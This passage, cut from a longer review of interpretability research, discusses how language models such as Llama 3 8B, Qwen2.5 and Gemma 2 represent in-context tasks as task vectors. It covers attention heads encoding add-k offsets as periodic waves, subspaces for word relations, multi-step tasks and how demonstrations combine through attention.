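The last task uses rectangles centred on the origin, with sides parallel to the axes. The lengths of the two sides set the task. Hong and colleagues trained on 32 combinations of lengths and computed vectors for a grid of 64. The vectors formed a smooth two-dimensional sheet, and two components explained 91.97% of their variance. Circles also took two components, although they have only one parameter, while addition, which has one parameter too, took one. The number of components is therefore a poor guide to the number of parameters unless one also looks at the shape the vectors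 form.

### Three heads in Llama 3 8B

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin et al., 2025) studies add-k in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which learned about numbers from ordinary text. Each prompt gives five demonstrations of the form "x → y", where y = x + k, followed by a query. x ranges from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. The model answers 87% of the prompts correctly.

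These tasks have the advantage that the query gives no hint of the task. Without demonstrations, a model cannot guess from "25 →" that it should add 17, whereas it might guess from "iPhone 5 →" that the answer is a company.

The model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The function-vector method of Todd and colleagues, which ranks heads by their individual effects, worked badly here. Adding up the outputs of the top 10 heads gave an accuracy of 5% without demonstrations, and the top 33 gave 31%. Hu and colleagues therefore searched for a set of heads that work well together. They gave each head h a weight c_h between 0 and 1 and built the vector

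v_k(c) = Σ_h c_h h_k

where h_k is the head's average output at the final arrow over five-shot prompts for add-k. They added this vector to the hidden state at the arrow of a prompt with no demonstrations, a third of the way through the network, and adjusted the weights to minimize

L(c) = E[ℓ(x, x + k; v_k(c))] + λ Σ_h c_h

The first term is the average prediction error, which is large when the model gives x + k a low probability. The second term penalizes each head used in the vector, which pushes the weights of unhelpful heads to zero.

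At the end of training, 33 heads had weights above 0.2, and 21 of those had the maximum weight of 1. The other 991 had weights below 0.01. Training used only 25 of the 30 offsets. On the other five, the weighted vector reached 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for ordinary demonstrations, so the weights did not merely fit the training offsets. An unweighted sum of the 33 heads' outputs reached 85% accuracy over all offsets.

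Some of these heads might only make the model answer with a number. To find the ones that carry k, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's output for each offset with its average over all 30 offsets. This mean-ablation removes the information about k but keeps what the tasks have in common. Accuracy stayed at 83% when they ablated every significant head except the 11 in layers 13 and 15.

They then kept the task information in one head at a time. A single head had little effect at its natural strength, so they multiplied its output by a whole number. Two heads in layer 15 reached 85% and 83% when scaled up, and one in layer 13 reached 66%. No other head exceeded 19% at any scale. Without scaling, the best head alone gave 21%, the best two 61% and all three 79%. The three heads seem to carry much the same information, and adding them together seems mainly to make the signal strong enough.

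This shows that the three heads are nearly sufficient. To test whether the model needs them, the researchers mean-ablated them in ordinary five-shot prompts, and accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. When they did the same with 20 random sets of three other significant heads, accuracy stayed at 86% or more in 95% of cases. Guessing among 30 offsets would give an accuracy of only about 3%, so some information about k must still reach the answer by other routes when the three heads are ablated.

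Hu and colleagues repeated the search in three other models. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best plain sum of selected heads in the third column. The last column gives the number of principal components, for each of the three main heads, that hold most of the variance between offsets:

| Model | Five demonstrations | Best sum of heads | Three heads | Components per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
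| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87 | 85 | 79 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50 | 62 | 60 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 | 75 | 70 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 34 | 29 | 8 |

In the two smaller Llama models, the vector works better than the demonstrations it came from, probably because averaging over many prompts gives a cleaner value of k than the model can extract from one prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best sum uses about 210 heads and still recovers little of the model's ability. A weighted sum does better, at 61%, but the claim that a few heads carry the task information is based mostly on the Llama family.

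### Six directions and the number 17

For each of the three heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct, Hu and colleagues ran PCA on the 30 average outputs, one per offset. Six components explained 97% of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly over the 29 dimensions that 30 centred vectors can span, six components would explain about 21%. Projecting each head's output onto its six components before adding the three together lowered accuracy only from 79% to 76%, so the other dimensions contribute little to the model's answers.

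Plotted against k, the coordinates along the first five components partly repeat at regular intervals. This suggested that the components were mixtures of simpler waves. Hu and colleagues searched over periods and phases for waves that they could build from the six components with little error, and found six, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. They then changed to a new set of six directions, in which each coordinate follows one wave:

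cos(2πk/T + φ)

where T is the period and φ is the phase, which determines where in its cycle the wave starts. This describes the same six-dimensional subspace with different axes.

The table shows such coordinates for k = 17 and three other offsets. For simplicity, every wave has a phase of zero except the second wave of period 10, which is a sine and so runs a quarter of a cycle behind the first. The phases and strengths of the waves in the real heads differ.

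| k | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10, cosine | Period 10, sine | Period 25 | Period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| 17 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| 18 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | −0.64 |
| 27 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | 0.88 | −0.97 |

The first four coordinates are identical for 7, 17 and 27, because 2, 5 and 10 all divide evenly into 10. They determine the units digit, 7, but contain no information about the tens digit. The last two coordinates change slowly with k. They separate the three offsets but differ only a little between 17 and 18, so they give a rough magnitude, and the first four are needed to determine the exact value.

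Hu and colleagues call the first four dimensions the unit subspace and the other two the magnitude subspace, and they tested this split by intervention. If the query is 25 and k is 17, the correct answer is 42, and an answer of 32 or 52 is wrong but has the right units digit. When they kept only the part of the strongest head's output inside the unit subspace, the model often gave the wrong answer but usually got the units digit right. When they removed only that part, the model gave many wrong answers, almost all with the wrong units digit. Similar tests support the magnitude subspace. The evidence is slightly weaker for the head in layer 13, which also carries k less well.

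Removing the period-2 direction alone, which encodes whether k is odd or even, barely increased errors. The direction may be redundant, because the two waves of period 10 already place k at one of ten points on a circle, which determines its units digit and therefore its parity. This seems likelier than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that parity is easy to get right because a random guess succeeds half of the time, since guessing would still produce many errors.

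The evidence is stronger for the short periods than for the long ones. As k goes from 1 to 30, a wave of period 10 repeats three times and a wave of period 2 repeats 15 times. A wave of period 25 completes just over one cycle and a wave of period 50 completes less than one, so many other slow curves would fit about as well. It is therefore safer to describe these two directions as representing magnitude than as waves with periods 25 and 50.

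Each head's output varies in six dimensions, but the sum of the three heads' outputs may vary in fewer than 18. Any wave of a given period is a mixture of a sine and a cosine of that period, so each period adds at most two dimensions, and period 2 adds only one when the inputs are whole numbers. If the waves fit exactly, the sum would vary in at most nine dimensions, and in only six if the phases also matched across heads.

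### One dimension or six?

Both papers studied addition of an unknown constant and averaged the outputs of attention heads over many prompts, but one found one dimension in a small model and the other found six in Llama. Their thresholds do not explain the difference, because one component is enough in the small model at either 97% or 99.9%, and a stricter threshold could only raise the count for Llama.

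The two models learned about numbers very differently. Pretrained models learn from text how people use numbers, and this affects how they represent numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that GPT-J represents a number as a point on a helix, a curve that winds around as it advances, and adds two numbers much as one adds angles on a clock face. The paper reports similar results for Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In these experiments, the prompt states both numbers, so the model has no hidden k to infer.

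Circles suit addition because they split it into smaller problems. As the interpretability company Goodfire explains in *a geometric calculator*, each circle only has to give the sum modulo its period, which is the remainder after division by the period. For 25 + 17, a circle of period 10 adds 5 and 7 to get 2, because 12 is one full turn plus 2. A circle of period 5 adds 0 and 2 to get 2. Neither circle has to represent that the answer is in the forties, because a rough estimate of its size can supply that.

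The same thing happens with other cyclic concepts. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, its representations of the days form a circle. Goodfire's *manifold steering* traces this to the model's training text, where "Monday" appears more often near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" than near other days. By contrast, the small transformer's number tokens started out as arbitrary symbols, and it learned to arrange its task vectors from a few addition tasks alone.

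Llama's vector for "add 17" therefore plausibly has six dimensions because the model encodes k in the format it already uses for numbers. Hu and colleagues point out the resemblance between the task vector and this number format, and suggest a deeper relation. Their results for Qwen2.5 7B fit this idea. Qwen splits numbers into digits, whereas the Llama models treat every number below 100 as a single token. One of Qwen's three main heads shows the periodic pattern, but the coordinates of the other two behave differently for offsets of 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30. Hu and colleagues attribute these differences to the digit tokens, though they did not test this by changing how the model splits numbers.

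Pretraining is probably not the whole explanation, because the small transformer's task vectors don't always lie on a line either. When Hong and colleagues trained it on 32 consecutive offsets instead of offsets spaced 3 apart, its task vectors formed a small helix, with odd and even offsets on separate arcs. Two components explained 84.48% of the variance and three explained 96.1%. This model was not trained on human text, so it must have developed the helix from the addition puzzles alone.

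The 32 offsets differ from the 16 that lay on a line in their number and in the gap between them. A wider range cannot explain the change in shape, because the 16 offsets went up to 46, while the 32 ended at 32 if they started at 1 like the others. Having both odd and even offsets cannot explain it either, since 1, 4, 7 and 10 also alternate between odd and even. One possible explanation is crowding. Thirty evenly spaced points on a line from −1 to 1 are only 0.07 apart, so a little scatter would be enough to make neighbours hard to tell apart. A direction for parity puts 17 and 18 at opposite ends, as in the first column of the table of waves, and directions that change more slowly with the offset can then separate 17 from 15 and 19.

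However, this model reached only about 90% accuracy, whereas the models with fewer offsets were nearly perfect. The helix might be a good solution to a harder problem, or a stage that further training would have straightened. Hong and colleagues trained all of these models for 1,000 steps and do not report longer runs.

Crowding in the test set cannot explain Llama's six dimensions either. If the wave description is right, testing Llama only on the offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10 would still produce vectors that zigzag between the two ends of the parity direction, whereas the small model's vectors for the same offsets lie on a line. Llama formed its representation of k while training on all sorts of numbers, so testing fewer offsets does not simplify it. Training fitted the small model's representation to exactly the offsets it would meet. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the model and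 its training data, and the task "add k" does not determine it alone.

Hu and colleagues point out that trigonometric functions describe both k and the numbers stated in a prompt. This resemblance does not establish that Llama reuses its format for ordinary numbers to represent k, because two sets of waves can have the same form, and even the same periods, and still lie in different directions. A more direct test would patch the model's representation of the number 17 into the subspace for k and check whether the model then adds 17.

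## Does a small subspace carry tasks defined by relations between words?

Unlike "add 3" and "add 4", relations such as "capital of" and "official language of" have no natural order, so we have no reason to expect their task vectors to lie along a line or a circle. The vectors could still share a small subspace. Tang and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by copying a small part of the hidden state from one prompt into another. Copying that part restores most of what the demonstrations contribute, but the part probably contains much of the answer as well as the task.

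### Seventy-three directions at layer 30

Tang and colleagues took 34 relations from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, and used 90 queries per relation. Each prompt has 12 demonstrations of one relation and a query about something the demonstrations do not mention. They paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one of the same length and format, for example one with shuffled labels.

They first copied the whole hidden state at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. This had almost no effect up to layer 14, a visible effect at layers 15 to 20 and a much larger one after layer 21. They ran the main experiments at layer 30 of 32, where their 98% threshold on cross-covariance selected 68 to 73 directions.

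The model answered 40.0% of the corrupted prompts correctly and 66.0% of the clean ones, so patching could restore at most 26 percentage points. Patching 73 directions raised accuracy to 60.5%, restoring 20.5 of those points (78.8%). Patching the other 4,023 directions left accuracy at 40.0%.

The table gives accuracy in percent for this experiment and two others. The last row covers translation from English into French or Spanish, where the model must infer the target language from the demonstrations. For its baseline, the model gets a prompt with Spanish demonstrations, and its output is scored against the French answer.

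| Model and task | Directions | Baseline | Demonstrations | Whole state | Subspace | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, relations | 73 of 4,096 | 40.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, relations | 45 of 3,584 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, languages | 92 of 4,096 | about 0 | 73.0 | 52.6 | 29.6 | 0.7 |

The complement also has some effect. In Llama, patching the whole state closes 98.1% of the gap on relations, so about a fifth of the gap closes only when the subspace and the complement are patched together. In Qwen, patching the complement alone lowers accuracy by 11.5 points.

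Tang and colleagues also tried to redirect the model from one relation to another. They used entities that take part in two relations, as a country has both a capital and an official language, and replaced the hidden state from one relation's prompt with the state from the other's. Replacing the whole state made Llama follow the new relation 76.0% of the time in one direction and 64.0% in the other, about as often as it answers correctly with demonstrations of that relation. They then compared subspaces of equal dimension:

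| What they replaced | Answers that follow the new relation (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 |
| The subspace for these relations | 58.8 |
| A random subspace | 2.3 |
| A subspace from an unrelated task | 3.3 |

In Qwen, replacing the subspace succeeded 59.0% of the time in one direction and 56.0% in the other, while replacing the complement succeeded 8.0% and 5.0% of the time. For languages, replacing the subspace succeeded 66.7% and 65.3% of the time, and replacing the complement never succeeded.

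The language results are hard to reconcile. Patching and swapping both use the subspace to put information from a French prompt into a run with Spanish demonstrations, yet the model produced the French word 29.6% of the time with patching and 65.3% with swapping. Tang and colleagues attribute the low patching figure to vocabulary and other factors outside the subspace, but this does not explain why swapping worked so much better.

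### What the 40% baseline contains

The paper calls the 40% figure a corrupted baseline in one place and a zero-shot baseline (a prompt with no demonstrations) in another. It is almost certainly the corrupted baseline, because the patching formula starts from the corrupted hidden state, the recovery rate subtracts the corrupted accuracy, and the list of conditions does not include a zero-shot prompt.

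If the labels are shuffled among countries and capitals, the prompt still contains twelve countries and twelve capitals, so a model given "France" at the end could reasonably output "Paris". That may be how Llama gets 40% right. If so, the corrupted prompt already supplies part of the task, and the 26-point gap measures the benefit of pairing the examples correctly.

Tang and colleagues also ran an experiment that starts without demonstrations. They computed how 12 demonstrations change the hidden state, split this change into a part inside the subspace and a part in its complement, and added each part separately to the run without demonstrations. Accuracy was about 66% with the part inside the subspace and 58% with the part in the complement, compared with 75% for the full prompt. With a single demonstration, the part in the complement gave only 39%, so the later demonstrations must have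 added something useful there. The finding that the complement restores nothing therefore depends on the corrupted baseline and does not show that the complement contains no information about the task.

### Too many directions for 34 relations

Tang and colleagues found more dimensions than the 33 that 34 relations can span, and sampling noise explains only some of the excess. When they used more examples to estimate the subspace, the number of dimensions fell from 69 but settled at 61 or 62, still almost twice the limit.

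The target matrix Y explains the rest, because each of its rows holds the unembedding vector of the first token of the correct answer rather than a label for the relation. Prompts about the capitals of France and Italy, for example, have the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" as their targets. The method therefore finds directions that distinguish answers, including answers within the same relation.

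A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that hidden states have one coordinate for the relation (1 for capital, −1 for language) and one for the country (1 for France, −1 for Italy). Suppose also that the unembedding vectors for "Paris", "Rome", "French" and "Italian" are perpendicular and have length 1. With one prompt per answer, in that order, the rows of the cross-covariance matrix are

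relation: (1, 1, −1, −1)/4

country: (1, −1, 1, −1)/4

The rows are perpendicular and both have length 1/2, so the two singular values are equal. The method therefore gives the country direction, which carries no information about the task, the same weight as the relation direction, and a 98% threshold keeps both. If the targets were 1 for capital and −1 for language, the method would keep only the relation direction. Real unembedding vectors for capitals probably share a component, which would give the relation direction more weight than in this example, but differences between the capitals would still give the country direction some weight.

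The language experiment shows the same thing with real data. It has only two tasks, French and Spanish, so one direction is enough to separate their averages, but the method selects 92.

### The task or the answer?

A subspace that contains the answer can pass a patching test without containing the task. The clean and corrupted prompts have the same query, so copying the answer from one to the other would raise accuracy. The swaps have the same weakness, because both prompts are about the same entity. If a patch from "official language of France" changes the output from "Paris" to "French", it may have transferred either the relation or just the word "French".

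Taking the patch from "official language of Italy" would separate the two explanations. If the patch carries the relation, the model should answer "French", and if it carries the answer, the model should say "Italian". The equal-dimension controls cannot separate them, because a random subspace contains very little of either, and a subspace from an unrelated task may miss the directions of these answers as well as the relations.

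The choice of layer makes the answer a more likely explanation, because by layer 30 the model has almost no layers left in which to apply a task to a query. Recovery also has to approach 100% toward the last layer when the whole state at the last token is patched, because the prediction depends only on that state. A curve that rises with depth therefore shows that useful information has reached this position, but not whether that information is a task or an answer.

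Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, patched the same model, Llama 3 8B, in a way that largely avoids this problem. Like Hendel and colleagues, they extracted each vector from a prompt with a dummy query, so the vector could not contain the answer to the query they tested. Patching worked best at layer 15 and less well at earlier and later layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the best layer was 24. The two studies use different tasks and scores, but their Llama results differ as one would expect if the middle layers represent the task and later layers mainly represent the answer.

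Research on other models supports this order:

- Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, also used dummy queries and found that task vectors generally worked best in the middle layers of three sizes of Gemma 3.
- *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares the best layer for inserting a function vector with the first layer where the unembedding vectors reveal the answer. When the answer becomes readable at all, it does so 10 to 25 layers later. For plurals in a Llama base model, the two layers are 8 and 24.
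- *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) finds that vectors inserted in early layers affect the output measures only after several more layers, while vectors inserted in late layers affect them immediately. The change comes between layers 18 and 20, where hidden states also begin to line up with the labels' unembedding vectors.
- *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) follows questions about days of the week through a Llama model. The number of days reaches the last token at about layer 15 and the starting day at about layer 18, where the answer also appears.

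*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* separates information from the demonstrations and information from the query more directly. Its main task is to name a thing from a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers patched a subspace in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. When they corrupted the labels of the demonstrations, the patch restored 88% of the lost log-probability of the correct answer near layer 40, and less in later layers. When they corrupted the query instead, it restored 98% near layer 42 and still 82% at layer 78. Apparently, the model finishes most of its processing of the demonstrations by the middle layers, and the subspace in late layers mainly carries the result for the query.

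Some of Tang and colleagues' other results also fit this reading. When they replaced relevant demonstrations with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell along with the alignment, within the subspace, between the hidden state and the correct answer's unembedding vector (correlation 0.79). They also repeated the relation swap at every layer and found that, in the middle layers, replacing the whole state started working at an earlier layer than replacing only the subspace. They suggest that the model has the task information at that point but has not yet compressed it. Alternatively, the relation may already occupy a small subspace there, but a method based on answers cannot find it until the model has computed them.

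The best evidence that the subspace contains the relation comes from prompts written in three formats (symbols, full sentences, and questions with answers). A silhouette score measures how well the hidden states cluster. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to others. When states from five relations were grouped by relation, the score was 0.41 inside the subspace and 0.11 in the full hidden state. When the same states were grouped by format, it was −0.01 inside the subspace and 0.13 in the full state. By this measure, the subspace separates relations but not formats. But all the answers to "capital of" are cities and all the answers to "official language of" are languages, so a subspace that encoded the answers rather than the relation would also cluster by relation.

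*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) studies linear maps that turn a model's representation of a subject, such as France, into its representation of the answer. The maps for many relations compress well together, which is independent evidence of shared structure. But overlap between relations can also come from spelling. The map for "first letter of a word" works for superlatives too, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

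Tang and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that a small subspace near the output carries most of what the model needs to answer correctly, but much weaker evidence that the relations themselves occupy a small subspace. The relations can span only 33 directions, so they probably take up fewer than the estimated 60 to 70. Determining how many would require an estimate from middle layers with relation labels as targets.

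### Three thousand tasks

Thirty-four relations with short factual answers cover little of what people ask language models to do. Tikhonov and colleagues built a dataset of 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers, and had two Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each task. The tasks include translation, classification, rewriting and open-ended writing. They made each vector from six demonstrations. A language model scored the outputs from 0 to 10, and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's on a sample of 50.

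Even at the best layer, the average correctness score in Llama 3 8B was below 3. The vectors did well on tasks with one simple step, such as translating a sentence into French or turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", but badly on many tasks with several parts. When asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with demonstrations gave a category for each item, while the model with the task vector only repeated the items in different orders. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so a vector can convey what kind of answer to give without enough information to get it right.

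To find out where the missing information was, Tikhonov and colleagues had Llama extract the colour, city and model of a car from a short advertisement, in the data format JSON. They compared the usual task vector, which they inserted at the arrow before the answer, with a series of vectors taken from matching positions inside the last demonstration's answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 advertisements:

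| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A vector for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow makes almost no difference. The words "color", "city" and "model" are the same in every example, so in those rows the separate vectors might just carry the next word. The other three rows are more informative. In one case, the demonstration was about a green car and the new advertisement about a gray one. A vector from just before "green" made the model write "gray", so at layer 15 it held something like "now give the colour". The colour, city and model all follow the same punctuation, but the vectors from before the city and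 the model did not produce the colour.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 when a prompt called for different operations on successive words. The vector before the answer contained only the first operation, and vectors for the later operations formed at the commas between the outputs. Patching the commas alone did not fully restore the later operations, so information about them seems to be spread over several positions. For some tasks that apply the same operation to every word, one vector was enough to produce the whole answer.

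Task vectors can also fail on single-part answers when the rule has to work in both directions. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, asked Llama 7B to switch the case of single letters, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". Task vectors reached 91% accuracy on lowercase letters alone and 99% on uppercase letters alone, but only 55% when a prompt mixed the two. With demonstrations, accuracy was 100% in all three settings.

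However, one vector can sometimes encode several subtasks. *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text, the vector for a complex visual task is approximately the sum of the vectors for its parts. Whether a model combines subtasks this way may depend on whether the task requires them simultaneously or in sequence.

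### How far the findings conflict

Tang and colleagues and Tikhonov and colleagues measured different things. A transformer can use several vectors in succession for one task, such as one each for the colour, the city and the model, while drawing all of them from the same small subspace, just as a route on a map can pass through many points in two dimensions. The two papers also agree where they overlap, since looking up a capital is a single-step task, the kind one vector handles well.

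The disagreement is about how far the result for relations extends. Tang and colleagues intervene once, at the token before a short answer, and evaluate only the output that follows. In the JSON task, an intervention at that position has almost no effect, and nothing in their experiments suggests that a better choice of directions would help. Tang and colleagues do not claim that a single subspace explains all prompting.

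Their own control is also evidence against one small subspace for every task. If all tasks shared the same 70 or so directions, a subspace from an unrelated task should have redirected the model more than 3.3% of the time. Different answer words may partly explain that failure, but the result still doesn't support a universal subspace. Tikhonov and colleagues' dataset would allow a much better test, because the vectors for its 3,096 tasks could span up to 3,095 dimensions, so finding that they fit in 70 would be striking. Neither team measured how many dimensions those vectors occupy.

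## How do separate demonstrations combine into one vector?

A task vector is taken from the end of the prompt, but its information about the task comes from the demonstrations before it. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how that information gets there in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers. In the lower half of the layers, each demonstration picks up information from earlier ones (contextualization). Attention heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers, then gather the resulting information at the last token (aggregation).

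### Which routes the information takes

Bakalova and colleagues found these steps by cutting routes between positions. To cut the route from position A to position B, they replaced the information B receives from A with what it would have received in a prompt of random words. If the model stays accurate when only a few routes remain, those routes are enough for the task.

In the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", the simplest set of routes tested carries information from "France" to "Paris", from "Japan" to "Tokyo", and from "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Italy" to the last arrow. These parallel routes preserved at least 85% of the model's full accuracy on copying words, giving past tenses and naming an athlete's sport, but less than 60% on capitalizing words and naming capitals.

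Most of the missing information travels between demonstrations, from one input to the next and from one output to the next. With ten demonstrations, adding these routes raised accuracy to at least 90% of the full model's. The same routes worked in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. In the capitals task, they mainly carry the type of word. Replacing the earlier outputs that feed into "Tokyo" with other cities did little harm.

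The routes into the last token carry the task's rule. Accuracy held up when the last token read different but valid demonstrations of the same task. When it read wrong pairs such as "France → London", accuracy collapsed on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, matching athletes to their sports, wrong pairs preserved more than 90% of accuracy, presumably because the model had already learned which sport each athlete plays and the demonstrations only had to show that the answer is a sport.

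Bakalova and colleagues also tested whether the last token attends most to demonstrations that resemble the query. When they replaced the vectors that determine attention with vectors from other valid prompts, accuracy barely changed. So in these tasks, the model does not answer by finding the most similar demonstration.

### Why the contributions nearly add up

An attention head's output at the last position is the weighted sum

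a = Σ_t α_t O V z_t

where z_t is the hidden state at position t, and V and O are the head's two linear transformations. The attention weight α_t depends on a score s_t, the inner product of a search vector at the last position and a key vector at position t:

α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

(The usual name for the search vector is "query", but it is not the query at the end of the prompt.)

Now group the positions by demonstration. Let E_i be the sum of exp(s_t) over the tokens of demonstration i, and let c_i be the output the head would produce if it could attend only to those tokens. Ignoring all other tokens,

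a = Σ_i (E_i / Σ_j E_j) c_i

The output is a weighted average of what each demonstration would contribute on its own. For example, if E₁ = 1 and E₂ = 3, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. Adding a third demonstration with E₃ = 4 changes the weights to 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, which reduces the first two weights but keeps their ratio at 1:3.

This is exact only for a single head whose scores and hidden states stay fixed. In a real model, contextualization makes each z_t depend on earlier demonstrations, and hiding a demonstration can change the search vector in later layers. A function vector also sums the outputs of many heads, each with its own weights. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether one weight per demonstration is enough to reconstruct the whole vector.

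Wang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the function vector v of a single prompt by summing the outputs of 20 heads at the last token. For each demonstration i, they ran the prompt again with a mask that let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query, and summed the outputs of the same heads to get a vector v_i. They then used least squares to find the weights w_i that bring Σ_i w_i v_i closest to v. The weights depend on position but are the same for a whole batch of prompts, so they cannot adapt to the words in any one prompt.

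The reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, and an average R² (the share of variation that the fit explains) of at least 0.875. When Wang and colleagues used the v_i of other prompts, the similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85 and R² 0.70 to 0.80. Using the right demonstrations therefore removes about half of the error left by using those from other prompts. Much of the fit comes from something that prompts for the same task share. We would expect this if every demonstration contributes roughly the same task vector plus a remainder of its own, although the shared part may also include the prompt format.

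The reconstructed vectors also recover most of the real vectors' accuracy when inserted into prompts without demonstrations. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models, they reached 82 to 112% of the real vectors' accuracy. R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, and the lowest value is no better than the mismatched fits.

The mask restricts only the last token, so v₅ can still contain information that the fifth demonstration picked up from the first four. Wang and colleagues therefore blocked all exchange of information between demonstrations and repeated the test. The fit was similarly good, and this exchange mainly changes how much weight each demonstration gets.

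### An ambiguous prompt

In the prompt "let → let, make → made, put → put, swim → swam, set → set, sing →", three demonstrations fit both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". Only "make → made" and "swim → swam" rule out copying, so the correct answer is "sang".

Wang and colleagues fitted weights to many prompts of this kind, with the clear demonstrations in second and fourth place. The table attaches their average weights to the words of this example:

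| Demonstration | Weight without exchange | Weight in the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| let → let | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| make → made | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| put → put | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| swim → swam | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| set → set | 0.35 | −0.01 |

Suppose each clear demonstration contributes 1, toward "past tense", and each ambiguous one contributes −1, toward "copy". Without exchange, the weighted sum is about −0.1, which slightly favours copying. In the normal model, it is about 0.6, which clearly favours the past tense. Real contributions are less opposed, because the vectors from all-ambiguous and all-clear prompts are quite similar, with a cosine similarity often above 0.8.

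Accuracy follows the same pattern. When Bakalova and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B ten past-tense demonstrations, seven of them ambiguous, it answered 95% of the queries correctly. With only the parallel routes, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts. In most of the errors, the model copied the query word.

Contextualization also shifts attention toward clear demonstrations. In ten-shot prompts with three clear demonstrations, those three would get 30% of the function-vector heads' attention to demonstrations under an even split. They received 32% when Wang and colleagues blocked the exchange of information between demonstrations, and 61% in the normal model. On ordinary prompts, contextualization mostly evens out a bias toward recent demonstrations. In the capitals task with ten demonstrations, it moved the average position of attention from 5.98 to 5.44, close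 to the 5.5 that an even split would give.

### Routing or content?

Contextualization could help by changing how much attention each demonstration gets (routing) or what information the last token takes from it (content).

Bakalova and colleagues replaced the activations that the last token attends to at some of the demonstrations. Replacing them at the ambiguous demonstrations had little effect. Replacing them at the clear ones with activations from all-ambiguous prompts brought accuracy close to zero. Accuracy also fell sharply when the replacements came from prompts with only clear demonstrations. A clear demonstration apparently has to pick up information about the ambiguous ones in its own prompt before it can outweigh them. But the experiment replaced keys and content together, so it doesn't show whether a clear demonstration then attracts more attention or carries different information.

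Wang and colleagues separated the two with a two-by-two test. They took the search and key vectors either from a run with exchange between demonstrations (1) or from a run without it (0), and did the same for the content. This gives four function vectors with accuracies F(routing, content). The contribution of routing is the average of its effect with each kind of content:

φ_routing = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

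and the contribution of content is

φ_content = ½[F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(1,0)]

Suppose accuracy were 40% with neither new routing nor new content, 70% with only new routing, 45% with only new content, and 80% with both. Routing would then contribute 32.5 points and content 7.5, which add up to the total gain of 40 points.

They ran the test on six Gemma and Llama models, with different tasks, numbers of demonstrations and, for ambiguous prompts, arrangements. The table counts the settings in which each contribution was at least 5 points:

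| Prompts | Routing only | Content only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 | 5 | 12 | 48 |
| Ambiguous | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 |

Routing helped in 146 of the 180 ambiguous settings, and new content helped in 56. On ordinary prompts, contextualization often made little difference or did harm, and both outcomes count as "neither". New content sometimes lowered accuracy, and Wang and colleagues could not determine when it would.

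Part of the preference for clear demonstrations exists before the demonstrations exchange information. When Wang and colleagues blocked this exchange in five-shot prompts, clear demonstrations still received more attention. The preference disappeared when they gave the ambiguous demonstrations the keys of clear ones. Computing the search vector from prompts with unrelated demonstrations moved attention toward the ambiguous demonstrations, whereas changing the query mainly reduced attention to all demonstrations. For capitalization, however, the query had more influence on which demonstrations the heads attended to.

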